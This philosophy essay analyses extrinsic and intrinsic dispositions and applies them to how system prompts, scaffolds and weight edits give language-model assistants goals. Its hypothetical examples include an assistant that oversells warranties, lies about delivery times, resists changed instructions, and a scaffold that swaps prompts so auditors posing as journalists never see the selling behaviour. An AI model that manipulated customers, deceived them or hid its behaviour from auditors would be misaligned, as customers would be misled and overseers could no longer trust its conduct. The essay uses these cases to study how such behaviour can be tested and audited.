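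McKitrick replies that many dispositions we already accept are no more natural. According to the encyclopedia, some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. Poisonous substances also damage the body in quite different ways. If things had to be deeply similar to share a disposition, we would have to give up most of the dispositions people talk about.

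This is a good reply to someone who accepts fragility and rejects vulnerability. It has less force against a philosopher who accepts only a few properties, such as electric charge, and never accepted fragility. *Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye, 2023) distinguishes dispositions, which are relatively uncontroversial properties that a thing has whenever it is disposed in a certain way, from powers, which are hypothetical properties that philosophers posit to explain why things are so disposed. Someone could consistently hold that all powers are intrinsic and that many dispositions are extrinsic. McKitrick's examples would threaten that position only if she were claiming that weight or vulnerability is a power, and her argument does not require that claim.

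### Park's rival definition

Park defines "disposition" differently, so that an object has a disposition if and only if it would interact with another object in a certain way under a certain condition. An interaction has to change both objects. When a hammer hits a glass, the glass breaks and the hammer gets negligible scratches. When someone takes cyanide, the person dies and the cyanide spreads through the body.

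He gives three reasons for preferring this definition to McKitrick's. It posits fewer properties, which makes it preferable by Ockham's razor. It is consistent with the definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" that Lewis and McKitrick share, whereas he thinks hers is not. And it fits the intuition that a glass would be fragile even if nothing else existed.

In the argument about consistency, Park says that the key can open the door because of its shape and solidity, which are intrinsic, so the power must be intrinsic too. But the key's shape is not enough, since the key has the same shape after the locksmith's visit and no longer opens the door. Park's definition does not rule out extrinsic dispositions either. Before the visit, it was true that if someone turned the key in the door's lock, the key would get slightly scratched and the door would unlock. Afterwards this was false, so by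 Park's definition the key seems to have lost a disposition without changing.

Park avoids this result by choosing another counterfactual, that the key would open the door if someone put the old lock back. He thinks McKitrick has to accept this as enough, because she agrees with Armstrong that a disposition can exist without manifesting. But Armstrong's point was about an unstruck glass that would break if someone struck it. After the visit, the door will stay shut even if someone puts the key in the lock and tries to turn it.

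Park's counterfactual is also true of far too many keys. The key to a bicycle shed in Osaka would open Shoemaker's front door if the door had a matching lock. So if we can imagine changing the lock, almost every key is disposed to open Shoemaker's door. Park says that his reply also covers weight, but it would give a woman on the Moon a different weight for every planet she might visit, unless we specify the planet.

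In the missile case, Park points out that the city would be vulnerable if someone destroyed the defence system. McKitrick can agree, since a city that would become vulnerable might not be vulnerable now. To describe an intrinsic disposition, Park needs the longer counterfactual that the city would suffer damage if the defences were gone and an enemy attacked. This is true whether or not the city has defences, but it does not show that the city lacks the extrinsic disposition.

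Park treats visibility differently. He denies that Saturn is disposed to be seen, because an astronomer who looks at Saturn changes and Saturn does not. He thinks we wrongly group "visible" with "fragile" because of its ending, and that an astronomer who calls Saturn visible means that other people in a similar position would see it too. But that is a claim about what would happen to Saturn in certain circumstances, which is what most philosophers expect of a disposition. Lewis treats a coloured disc as disposed to cause a sensation of yellow in him, and looking at a disc does not change it any more than looking at Saturn changes Saturn. So Park's definition excludes dispositions that even Lewis, who defends the intrinsic view, accepts, and Park seems to be changing the meaning of "disposition".

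Park thinks McKitrick cannot call the lone glass fragile, since a universe containing only the glass has no blows or breakages. But her marks require only a kind of event that would count as the manifestation and a kind of circumstance that would bring it about. Neither has to occur, just as a recipe for bread has a characteristic result even if nobody ever bakes it. McKitrick can also allow that fragility is intrinsic, in which case the lone glass is fragile because its duplicates are. A lone key is a more useful test. It would still have the shape to open locks of a certain design, but it could hardly have the power to open Shoemaker's front door in a universe without that door. Intuitions about lone objects therefore do not favour Park's definition.

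Park also appeals to Ockham's razor, arguing that we should accept extrinsic dispositions only if they explain what we observe, as electrons and black holes do. This demand would be fair if McKitrick were positing something new, but everyone already accepts the key, the lock and their shapes, and Vetter's account derives the key's power from facts about them. Ockham's razor is therefore a reason not to treat the power as fundamental, but not a reason to deny that the key can open the door.

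### Three ways to describe one key

Park's longer counterfactual about the city is an instance of a general translation. Let x be a thing, E a fact about its surroundings, M a manifestation and C a trigger. For the key, E is the fact that the front door has a lock of design L.

| Wording | General form | Applied to the key | After the locksmith fits a different lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | x, being in surroundings E, is disposed to M when C | The key is disposed to open the front door when someone turns it in the lock | The key has lost this disposition |
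| Intrinsic | x is disposed to M when C and E both hold | The key is disposed to open a door when the door has a lock of design L and someone turns the key in it | The key still has this disposition, but the front door no longer meets the conditions |
| System | The system of x and E is disposed to produce M when C | The key and door together are disposed to end up with the door open when someone turns the key | The system has changed and lost this disposition |

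The extrinsic and intrinsic wordings are not quite equivalent, because a key can be disposed to open locks of design L in a town that has none. To match the extrinsic wording, the intrinsic one must add that E holds, as in "the key opens locks of design L, and the front door has one." With that addition, we can use the same three wordings for a glass and its packing, a city and its shield, or a model's weights and its system prompt.

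The system wording has a precedent in Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions*. Lewis supposes that if he and a disc came together, the disc would cause a sensation of yellow in him. We could say that the disc is disposed to influence him, that he is disposed to respond to the disc, or both. We could also say that Lewis and the disc form a two-part system that is disposed to respond when its parts come together. Lewis says "it does not matter which we say" when the matching counterfactual is true.

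Attributing the disposition to the whole system gives Lewis a partial reply to McKitrick's counterexamples, since two exact duplicates of the system, key and door included, would be disposed alike. Whenever a disposition depends on something outside its bearer, we can enlarge the bearer until it includes everything the disposition depends on. The disposition is then intrinsic to the larger whole. But this does not defend the principle Lewis stated, which covers keys as well as systems. If it is literally true that the key has lost a disposition, the principle is false. To keep the principle, Lewis would have to say that only the system ever had the power to open that door.

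The choice of wording matters in cases with finks. Lewis imagines that coming near the disc would change him so that he would not see yellow. His disposition to respond to the disc and the disposition of the two-part system are then both finkish, meaning that they would vanish just as the disc arrived. The disc's disposition is not finkish. It is a disposition to influence an unchanged Lewis, so it never has occasion to manifest. Similarly, an electronic lock could switch to a new code as soon as any card touches it. Nothing is wrong with the card, but a technician who knew only that the card and lock fail together might waste time testing the card.

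Both translations require us to know what E is, which can be difficult in practice. It is easy for the key, but for a city's vulnerability, E might include the shield, its crew, its electricity supply and the treaty under which it operates. For a singer's recognisability, it includes the memories of millions of people. Pickup observes that in nearly all of these examples it is hard to see what the thing's potentiality depends on, and that Vetter's answer is, in effect, that it depends on the case. We could write "whatever surroundings it takes" in place of E, but then the intrinsic wording would be uninformative, as Johnston saw with colours. People can use the extrinsic wording without a complete list of what E includes. For example, a tenant can know that a key opens the front door without knowing anything about the lock's design.

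### What the choice of wording changes

If all three wordings are true, choosing between them cannot change what happens when someone turns the key, but it can change what people expect in other situations, what they do about a problem and whom they hold responsible.

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and keeps a copy of the key. The landlord thinks of it as a key that opens the flat, so she changes the lock. The key can no longer open that door, even though the tenant still has it. The landlord then fits the old lock to another flat she owns. If she had thought of the key as one that opens any lock of that design, she would have realized that the former tenant could now get into the second flat.

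The extrinsic wording holds the surroundings fixed, so it is convenient for predictions about tonight but unreliable after a change that nobody has mentioned. The intrinsic wording lets the surroundings vary and is therefore the better guide to what the key will do elsewhere, but it doesn't specify whether any door the landlord cares about has such a lock. An insurer assessing the first flat's security might prefer the system wording, since it can check this directly by trying that key in that door, although it would learn nothing about the second flat from doing so.

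The wordings also suggest different remedies, because people tend to try to fix whatever they describe as having the disposition. A patient who speaks only Portuguese, in an English hospital where none of the staff do, is at risk of getting the wrong treatment because nobody understands her. A manager who describes her as prone to being misunderstood may offer her English lessons, while one who describes the ward and the patient together as prone to misunderstandings is more likely to hire an interpreter. Either measure would reduce the risk, but the lessons would take much longer to help.

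If she does get the wrong treatment, the hospital might say that she was vulnerable, as though this were a fact about her alone, but her duplicate in a Lisbon hospital would not have been vulnerable in the same way. The extrinsic wording doesn't settle who was at fault either. Perhaps the hospital should have found an interpreter, the patient should have brought her bilingual daughter, or nobody could have done anything in time. To decide between these, we need facts that we can't get by translating between the three wordings: who could have changed the surroundings, who knew of the danger and whose job it was to act.

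## What a prompt does to a disposition

A system prompt is external to a model's weights, as a lock is to a key. It can trigger a disposition that the weights already have, or it can be a condition for having the disposition at all. It can also mask a disposition, help to add or remove one as a fink does, or mimic one by producing the behaviour without the goal. An assistant's reply to a customer is often consistent with several of these roles, but they imply different results when someone edits the prompt.

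### Triggers, conditions, masks, finks and mimics

Suppose careless training has left a model prone to push extended warranties whenever a purchase costs more than £500. The consumers' association, unaware of this, writes a system prompt that includes the typical price of a washing machine, £550, and its assistant starts pushing warranties. The prompt is a trigger, because it contains no instruction about warranties and the assistant would have done the same if the customer had mentioned the price herself. One test for a trigger is therefore to supply the same information by another route and see whether the behaviour still occurs.

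The retailer's instruction to maximise sales, by contrast, stays in the context window for the whole conversation, while the customer's messages, such as a complaint about the price, act as triggers. If the same messages get neutral answers without the instruction, it is natural to count the instruction among the circumstances of possession. An experimenter can test this by trying a wide range of customer messages with and without the instruction, and checking whether the assistant pursues sales in response to all of them with it and none of them without it.

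*Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) uses "antidotes" for what Johnston calls masks, such as the packing around a glass. Someone who has taken a medical antidote can swallow a poison and live, although the poison hasn't changed. A deployer who noticed the warranty habit might add "never mention warranties" to the prompt. If this only masks the habit, the habit should return when the deployer deletes the line. Even with the line in place, the habit may appear in a form the instruction doesn't cover, such as recommending a "protection plan".

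A fink has to react to the trigger. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* quotes Martin's original example, a machine that senses when a conductor touches a dead wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. On a "reverse cycle", it makes a live wire dead instead, like Lewis's circuit breaker. A system prompt alone is not usually a fink, because it is in place before the customer writes anything and stays the same afterwards. But a scaffold can be one. Suppose the retailer's scaffold scans each message and, if a customer says she is a journalist, swaps the sales prompt for a neutral one before it calls the model. Until she says so, the assistant is disposed to oversell to a customer who says she is a journalist, but the swap removes that disposition before the model replies.

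Under Lewis's revised analysis in *Finkish Dispositions*, whether a glass is fragile depends on what it would do if it were struck and kept the property that makes it breakable. Similarly, an auditor can send the journalist's message while blocking the swap, and see whether the assistant oversells. In the opposite arrangement, which is like Martin's dead wire, the scaffold inserts the sales prompt only when a customer mentions money. An auditor who asked about opening hours would then correctly find no goal of selling, because the assistant would not have that goal until the prompt was inserted.

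Lewis also describes a mimic, an example he credits to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but calling it fragile would be misleading at best. A system prompt can similarly make an assistant look as if it has a goal. Suppose the prompt contains a paragraph praising the £900 machine and an instruction to give that paragraph in reply to every question about washing machines. The first reply would look like skilled salesmanship. An obstacle would help test whether the assistant has the goal of selling. If the customer says she has only £500 and the assistant repeats the paragraph, it probably doesn't have that goal.

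A goal can come from a prompt, outside the weights, without being a case of mimicry. Lewis points out that some dispositions can work indirectly. In his slightly simplified account, HIV weakens the body's defences and other pathogens do the killing, yet we still call it a lethal virus. He thinks the concept of fragility requires a certain direct way of breaking, whereas the concept of a lethal virus doesn't require a direct way of killing. The definition of a goal similarly doesn't specify how the goal must be caused, so an assistant that keeps adapting its means in order to sell can meet it even if the retailer typed in the instruction a minute ago.

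### Where behaviour alone cannot decide

These tests separate the clear cases, but two roles can produce exactly the same outputs. Bird describes an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin. When provoked, he might take a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, or he might bite his tongue. The drug changes the physiology behind his temper, so it makes his irascibility finkish. Biting his tongue leaves the physiology unchanged and only interferes with the display of anger, so Bird treats it as an antidote. An onlooker sees a calm man either way. Likewise, an instruction not to mention warranties could stop the network from ever representing a chance to sell one, or it could let that representation form and then keep it out of the reply. A researcher would have to examine the activations to find out which.

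The answer also depends on what has the disposition. For Bird, a fink removes a disposition's causal basis, while an antidote interferes with the other conditions that the disposition needs. If the whole causal basis of the warranty habit lies in the weights, no prompt can be a fink for it, because prompts don't alter the weights. But if the causal basis of the goal of selling includes the sales prompt, a scaffold that swaps prompts can remove that basis, as a fink does. Similarly, in Bird's version of Martin's example, the machine makes the wire dead by changing its surroundings, cutting its connection to a generator.

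It is also hard to say whether an instruction masks a disposition or the disposition is absent. Lewis suspects that these may only be two ways of describing the same facts. We can say that arsenic is disposed to kill and that antidotes mask this disposition, or we can say that arsenic is disposed to kill anyone who takes it without an antidote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the old conditional definition by holding that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but only to break when struck without the packing. Someone could similarly say that the assistant is now disposed only to push warranties when the instruction is absent, so the instruction masks nothing.

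Bird objects to rewriting dispositions like this because we can rarely list all the antidotes, and because the longer description may explain less. Suppose a man who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, dies from a cobra bite. He dies because the venom is poisonous. We can't explain his death by saying that the venom is disposed to kill people who have taken no antidote to any poison, because he had taken one. Similarly, an instruction to keep quiet about warranties might stop an assistant from lying about them, but the assistant might still lie about delivery times. Saying that it is prone to deceive customers would help to explain that lie, but not if we added "when its prompt has no instruction against any form of deception", because its prompt had one.

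Chance makes all of these tests harder. Hájek points out that a fragile glass can have a 10% chance of surviving any given blow, so it isn't strictly true that it would break if struck. Similarly, a model that samples its outputs may show a masked habit in only one conversation in fifty, so an auditor who reads ten polite transcripts has learned little about whether the habit is gone.

No number of transcripts will show whether an instruction such as "maximise sales" triggers a disposition the model already has or is a condition for having one. This is because anyone can say that the weights were already disposed to sell when instructed to, and that the retailer who gave the instruction only triggered that disposition.

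### One formula and two readings

Write θ for the weights, s for the system prompt and x for everything else in the context window. For each possible output y, the weights fix a probability

π_θ(y | s, x)

which is the probability of y given s and x. (This assumes fixed sampling settings and ignores small rounding differences.)

We can treat the model as a function of two inputs, the prompt s and the customer's messages x, written f_θ(s, x). Or we can fix the prompt and treat it as part of the system that receives the messages, which gives a function of x alone, f_{θ,s}(x). Both functions give the same probabilities for every prompt and message, so no output could be evidence for one reading over the other.

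Applied to the two shopping assistants, the readings give three true descriptions, assuming that both prompts work:

1. The weights are disposed to sell when the prompt asks for sales, and to protect the customer when the prompt asks for that. The two assistants share this disposition.
2. The system of weights and retailer's prompt is disposed to sell, and the system of weights and association's prompt is disposed to protect the customer. These are two systems with different dispositions.
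3. One copy of the weights, running under the retailer's prompt, is disposed to sell, while its duplicate, running under the association's prompt, is disposed to protect the customer.

These three correspond to the intrinsic, system and extrinsic wordings for the key. The third treats the prompt as part of the copy's surroundings, without building it into the trigger or counting it as part of the bearer. Hájek offers the first two options for the sorcerer's glass: we can build the glass's environment into the trigger or count it as part of the bearer.

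It may seem artificial to treat a prompt as part of the system, since a prompt is text and weights are numbers. But Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a prompt has exactly the same effect as a certain change to the weights. In each layer of a typical language model, a small network processes what attention has brought in from earlier tokens. Let W be the first matrix of weights in that network. For a given token, let a be what attention delivers without the prompt and a′ what it delivers with the prompt. With the prompt, the network computes Wa′. To get the same result without the prompt, we need a change M to the weights such that (W + M)a = Wa′, which means that Ma = W(a′ − a). Provided that a is not zero, the smallest such change is

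M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖ is its length. This works because aᵀa = ‖a‖², so multiplying M by a gives W(a′ − a). Everything the network does afterwards is then the same as it would have been with the prompt.

Dherin and colleagues extended the proof to stacks of layers and checked it on a ten-layer network trained on a simple prediction task, where the two computations agreed to within about a millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a layer based on Google's Gemma models.

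However, M depends on a and a′, which vary from token to token. The retailer's prompt therefore corresponds to a different change at each token, and in general no single altered model matches it exactly. The computer doesn't make these changes when a customer writes to the assistant. Dherin and colleagues stress that the two computations are equivalent only in their results.

An engineer can still look for a single lasting change to a model's weights that approximates the effect of a prompt. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) fitted such changes to sets of examples and saved them in a small model, Gemma 3 1B. The edited model then did the task without the instruction.

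| Task | Original model with the instruction | Edited model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying short lists of numbers | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% correct | 92.7% correct |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% correct | 47.6% correct |
| Recalling 32 made-up facts | 100% correct | 91% correct |
| Rewriting toxic comments politely | 6.7% toxicity | 6.2% toxicity |

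Accuracy on the made-up facts fell considerably when the questions had a different form from those used to compute the edit. None of these tasks involves pursuing a goal over a conversation, so the results don't show whether a goal such as "maximise sales" would persist under the same kind of edit.

If it did, the retailer could delete its prompt and still have an assistant that tries to sell. The two assistants' weights would no longer be identical, though customers might notice little difference. Whether a goal is extrinsic can therefore depend on where an engineer stores an instruction, just as McKitrick's city can owe its safety to a foreign shield or to its own interceptors. When circumstances change, a retailer that relies on a prompt can replace it before the next conversation, but if the retailer has edited the weights, every copy of them includes the change.

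### Weight, mass and narrow content

McKitrick's example of weight offers a way to fit the three descriptions together. A copy of a model keeps its whole pattern of responses across prompts wherever a company installs it, as the woman keeps her mass on the Moon, but its goal can change with the prompt, as her weight changes with gravity. Duplicates must share the pattern, because the same θ gives the same probabilities for every s and x. They can differ in the goal that they have under their current prompts. So the pattern is intrinsic to the weights and the current goal is extrinsic to them. (Confusingly, a model's weights are on the side of mass in this comparison.)

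The comparison with weight also explains how a researcher can know a great deal about the association's assistant and still be wrong about the retailer's. She has studied the model in only one deployment. One weighing would be enough for a physical object, because weight is mass multiplied by the strength of gravity, and two objects that weigh the same on Earth also weigh the same on the Moon. No such formula predicts the effect of a prompt. In Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, the same instruction to serve only the customer moved GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in opposite directions, so nobody could have worked out one model's response from the other's.

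Mass is also a single number, whereas the pattern is far too large to write down. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of a hundred tokens. Researchers can only sample the pattern and guess the rest, so saying that a model has one tells us little until someone has described it.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly proposed that the beliefs of Putnam's woman on Earth and her counterpart on the other planet share a "narrow content", which is a function from contexts to contents. The function gives a belief about water when the context is Earth and a belief about the other planet's liquid when the context is that planet. A model's pattern of responses is likewise a function from prompts to goals.

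One difficulty for Fodor was how to state a narrow content, since any word we use for it, such as "water", already has the content that our own context gives it. He later gave up the idea. The pattern of responses is easier to investigate, because anyone with access to the model can try another prompt and see how the model responds. More importantly for goals, a prompt changes what the network computes, whereas the chemistry of the lakes makes no difference to what happens inside the two women. Someone who thought all mental states were intrinsic could therefore still accept that a prompt changes a goal, provided the goal belongs to the running process and not to the weights.

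### Inside one bearer and outside another

Whether a disposition is extrinsic thus depends on whether we attribute it to the weights or to the instance, which is the model as it runs on this one conversation. The retailer's prompt produces cached activations, which are outside the weights but inside the instance. An exact duplicate of the instance would have the same cache, so it would be just as disposed to sell. Tools, permissions and users are outside both the weights and the instance.

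| What the disposition depends on | Relative to the weights | Relative to the instance | A disposition that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system prompt the model has processed | Outside | Inside | Pursuing sales |
| The description of a payment tool in the context window | Outside | Inside | Trying to take a payment |
| The working tool and permission to use it | Outside | Outside | Completing a payment |
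| A prompt the scaffold will load if a journalist appears | Outside | Outside | Turning neutral for journalists |
| What this customer already believes | Outside | Outside | Persuading this customer |

The choice of bearer also affects whether we should call a prompt a mask. Handfield argues in *Unfinkable dispositions* that an object's disposition can't be masked or finked by something inside the object. Lewis's sorcerer is separate from the glass, so the glass is still fragile. But if he had enchanted the glass in advance to turn itself rubbery on impact, Handfield thinks it would have "a rather odd form of non-fragility". The instruction never to mention warranties is outside the weights, so it can mask a tendency of theirs, but it is inside the instance that has processed it. On Handfield's view, that instance therefore isn't prone to push warranties, rather than having a masked tendency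 to do so. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, also use finks to decide which system has a disposition.

Bird's irascible man is a difficulty for Handfield. The man's self-control comes from inside him, yet Bird still calls him irascible while he is restraining himself. This seems to match ordinary usage, perhaps because we expect the man's temper to show on a bad day. An instance might be like him if a persistent customer could talk it out of the instruction. Saying that the instance has a tendency under weak control would then be more informative than saying it has no tendency.

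Extrinsic dispositions can also be masked. Handfield holds that a thing's weight depends on the gravitational field, which is part of the disposition's basis. A child who meddles with the scales is not part of that basis and only prevents the right reading. Similarly, if the retailer's prompt is part of the basis of the assistant's goal of selling, a filter that deletes product names from the assistant's replies only masks that goal. The assistant still has the goal, but its customers see no sign of it.

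Lewis resists attributing a disposition to a thing when the effect comes from its surroundings. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because his very big brother would defend him. Lewis attributes the protective disposition to the brother, not to Willie. McKitrick could say that Willie has an extrinsic disposition as well. Suppose a shopping assistant never overspends because a clerk checks every order. Using McKitrick's wording, the shop can call the assistant safe with money, which is true as long as the clerk is there. Lewis's wording is a better warning for a second shop that wants to buy the assistant and has no clerk.

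### Personas, new tools and empty prompts

A prompt may describe a character instead of an outcome. For example, "You are Max, the best salesman in Yorkshire" doesn't tell the assistant to sell anything. If the assistant starts selling, the prompt seems to have triggered something the weights had learned about salesmen. But the description also remains throughout the conversation, so it resembles a circumstance of possession, a condition under which the assistant has the goal. The prompt can play both roles, since the weights can be disposed to sell when the prompt describes a salesman while the instance has the goal of selling. Alternatively, if the assistant adopts Max's patter but loses interest in the sale at the first objection, it is mimicking him without having his goal.

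Tools raise a different problem, because connecting one may either reveal an existing goal or help to create a new one. Suppose the retailer's assistant never completes a sale until the retailer connects a payment tool, and then completes dozens. If the assistant already had the goal of making sales, it should have been pursuing it in less effective ways, such as directing customers to the checkout page. If it did nothing of the kind, the tool may have helped to create the goal. A tool comes with a description in the context window, and the words "use this to close the sale" can work like an instruction. An experimenter can separate the two effects by giving one assistant the description with a tool that always fails, and another a working tool with a neutral description.

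In the formula, an empty system prompt is one more value of s. Training shaped what the model does with an empty prompt, just as it shaped what the model does with the retailer's, and the user's message is still in the context window. So we can't assume that a model shows its own goals when it has no system prompt, or that prompts merely add to these goals or cover them up. Weight has no neutral setting either. A woman far from any planet weighs nothing, but we wouldn't call that her real weight. We usually quote weights for Earth because we live there, and the response to an empty prompt may be a useful standard in the same way if many people use the model without a system prompt.

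An empty prompt does not show which behaviour is masked. Suppose an assistant pushes warranties under an empty prompt and never mentions them under the association's. The association's prompt may be masking a standing tendency. But perhaps the assistant imitates a typical shop when it has no other information, and has no such tendency once a prompt identifies its employer. Handfield defines ideal conditions as ones without outside finks or antidotes, and admits that we have little grasp of what finks and antidotes are except as things that make the conditional false. Anyone who assumes that an empty prompt provides ideal conditions has therefore already assumed that the association's prompt masks a tendency. It would be better evidence of a mask if the assistant pushed warranties under many unrelated prompts, such as ones for a travel agency and a phone shop, and stopped only when an instruction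 forbade it.

### Whether obedience is a goal

A model that pursues almost any aim its deployer states need not have the single goal of following its prompt, because a disposition to take on goals need not itself be a goal. Wax takes the shape of any mould, but it does nothing to compensate when the mould is cracked. A good butler, who also does whatever his employer asks, does have obedience as a goal, because he finds ways to obey when obeying is difficult. He queries an unclear order, ignores a stranger who claims to speak for his employer, and checks afterwards that the job is done.

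A retailer could test which of these its assistant resembles. It could garble part of the prompt and see whether the assistant asks what was meant, or have a customer paste in forged instructions from head office. The most useful test may be to change the assistant's instructions halfway through, from selling as much as possible to giving impartial advice. An assistant that sells only because the retailer wants it to should stop, while one that now has selling as its own goal has a reason to continue, or to reinterpret the new instructions so that it can.

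If the retailer's and the association's assistants both have obedience as a goal, they share that goal, and one sells to the customer and the other protects the customer as a way of obeying. If they are more like wax, they have different goals and share only a readiness to take on goals from a prompt. GPT-5.1's behaviour in the flight experiment, where the instruction to serve the customer backfired, fits neither account well. Even a model with obedience as a goal would need a way to decide whose instructions count, since the retailer, the customer and the developer may all have given it some.

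## Whether prompt and scaffold are part of what has the goal

The three descriptions of the shopping assistants differ on whether the retailer's prompt is part of what has the goal of selling or part of its surroundings. Barack and Jaegle offer a way to settle such questions in their work on intelligence. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, point out that it has McKitrick's four marks of a disposition, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context rather than to the agent alone. On their view, "this agent is intelligent" is shorthand for a claim about the agent in a particular context. If the argument also works for goals, then "this model wants to sell" is shorthand too, and the thing that wants to sell includes more than the model's weights.

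They define an agent as, at a minimum, a policy that maps situations and rewards to actions, plus whatever carries out the policy. In a shopping assistant, the agent would be the weights and the computer that runs them. The context can include tools, other agents and a whole culture.

### A battery, a wire and a socket

Barack and Jaegle start with a circuit made of a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket, which is disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in. They propose three conditions for attributing a disposition to a whole system:

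1. No smaller system made from only some of its parts has the disposition.
2. The whole system has it.
3. Some change to the system would stop the disposition from manifesting, but the unchanged system does manifest it under some conditions.

The circuit contains six smaller systems, each part alone and each pair of parts, and none of them can light a bulb. Alone, the battery is disposed to produce a current, the wire to conduct one, and the socket to pass one on to a bulb. Among the pairs, the battery and wire have nowhere to put the bulb, the wire and socket have no source of current, and the battery and socket aren't connected. The disposition to light a bulb therefore belongs to all three parts together. The circuit also meets the third condition, because the bulb lights unless a short circuit prevents it.

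The third condition rules out what Barack and Jaegle call an autofink, a system that has a disposition and also prevents itself from manifesting it. They argue that autofinks are impossible:

1. Suppose that a system is disposed to do M in circumstances C.
2. Then it would do M if C came about.
3. Suppose that it is also its own fink, so that some part of it would stop it from doing M if C came about.
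4. Then it would not do M if C came about, which contradicts step 2.

This gives them a way to test whether we have assigned a disposition to the right system. Suppose we say that the battery is disposed to light bulbs, but when we hold a bulb against it nothing happens, although nothing outside the battery has interfered. The battery would have to be an autofink, so we must have made a mistake, and the best explanation is that we named too small a system.

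Step 2 is half of the old definition of dispositions by conditionals, which Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, considered "decisively refuted" by Martin's examples. Barack and Jaegle reply that the conditional is about wires as they actually are, without finks attached. But some actual things do have finks attached, such as the fire that Handfield and Bird describe in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, which burns in a fireplace with a heat detector and a sprinkler. The fire is disposed to burn the house down if it gets too hot, but if it did, the sprinkler would put it out. So step 2 is false as a general claim. However, Barack and Jaegle need it only when nothing outside the system interferes, so their test could survive if nothing can be its own fink.

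### Lost in Manhattan and in the woods

Their main argument uses three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto sets out from his hotel for the Metropolitan Museum without any aid. He takes wrong turns and doubles back, but the street grid limits where he can end up, and he eventually arrives. Notto carries a notebook of directions and gets there sooner. Wotto has gone for a hike, lost his phone and can only wander about the woods.

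Nothing is interfering with Wotto, yet he would not find his way if he tried. Barack and Jaegle conclude that either he isn't disposed to navigate or we have attributed the disposition to the wrong system. The system that can navigate is Otto in Manhattan, or Notto in Manhattan with his notebook. Barack and Jaegle think their conclusion holds for agents in general, because an agent's performance usually collapses outside the context it has adapted to.

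Treating a missing phone as a fink seems odd, because a fink removes a disposition's basis and losing the phone removes nothing from Wotto. Barack and Jaegle answer that a fink doesn't have to do anything. For example, coffee may dispose someone to stay awake, but it won't keep them awake in a room without enough oxygen. On this view, too many things count as finks. A match would not light on the Moon, but most people would still say it is disposed to light when struck, because the presence of oxygen is one of the conditions under which the disposition manifests.

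Barack and Jaegle call a version of this problem "profound". A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Notto might similarly need a notebook that is not part of him or of any system that navigates. They add the condition that something outside the agent is part of the system only if the agent needs it for this type of task and not for tasks of every type. Otto needs oxygen for tennis and arithmetic as well as for finding museums, so oxygen is not part of the system. The same reasoning would also exclude Otto, since he is present whatever he does. Barack and Jaegle avoid this result by taking the agent as given, "for better or worse". They say their conditions fit a range of central cases and may fail in others.

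Applied to the seller's assistant, the condition excludes the electricity supply and the general code that calls the model, and includes the product search, the payment tool and the sales prompt. It also seems to include the customer, because the assistant needs her to sell anything but not to translate a manual. But nobody would say that the customer is part of what is trying to sell her a new washing machine.

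Barack and Jaegle could reply that the customer is an input. They draw a similar distinction when they ask whether Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening are two different systems. In y = mx + b, the parameters m and b stay fixed while the variable x changes. Notto's notebook may be like m, and the time of day like x. Similarly, the retailer's prompt could be a parameter and the customer a variable. But Barack and Jaegle take no stand on which features of a context are parameters. For a language model, the choice is between f_θ(s, x), which treats the prompt s as an input, and f_{θ,s}(x), which treats it as a parameter. No output could show which is right, so their test can't either.

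### Whether anything can block its own disposition

Philosophers also disagree about whether an object's intrinsic properties can fink or mask its dispositions. Handfield and Bird argue that they can't, at least not permanently. Joon's body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, so he adds some to his milky drinks. Jim's body makes its own. Neither gets a stomach ache, but we call only Joon lactose intolerant. The difference seems to be that Jim's lactase is intrinsic to him.

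Randolph Clarke thinks that dispositions can have intrinsic finks. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, reports Clarke's example of a strong man who acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke thinks the man is still strong, since whatever made him strong is still there until he touches the weight. Lauren Ashwell's example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. Anyone can swallow it whole without harm, but it still seems poisonous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven critics of the view that dispositions can't have intrinsic finks, including Bird in an unpublished manuscript.

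Choi replies that Clarke's reasoning would give ordinary things absurd dispositions. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust, but a layer of oxide forms on it and protects it. Choi says that if the strong man is still strong, then aluminium is disposed to rust and a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky.

Kittle tries to explain why only some of these cases seem absurd. One factor is how reliably a disposition manifests. In a childhood game of American football, Clarke once broke free of the defenders but dropped the ball before he could score. Suppose a boy like him would score in 30% of such runs and drop the ball in 20%. He can be disposed to do both, and his disposition to drop the ball sometimes masks his disposition to score. A healthy bird, by contrast, flies nearly every time it tries, so it isn't also disposed to fall in the same conditions, though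 it may be disposed to fall in a vacuum.

Language models sample their outputs, so many of their dispositions are more like the boy's than the bird's. An assistant disposed to close sales might also be disposed to ramble, and lose a fifth of its customers by boring them. It would then sometimes block its own disposition to close sales, without contradiction. Barack and Jaegle's proof works only if a disposition manifests whenever its circumstances occur. They can still ask whether the assistant closes sales more often with some part of its context than without it, but this measures how much that part helps, and things outside the assistant, such as a customer's good mood, can help too.

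Their test has another limitation, which applies even to reliable dispositions. Handfield defines finks as external to the basis of a disposition. We therefore can't use finks to discover what the basis includes, because we have to know that before we can call anything a fink.

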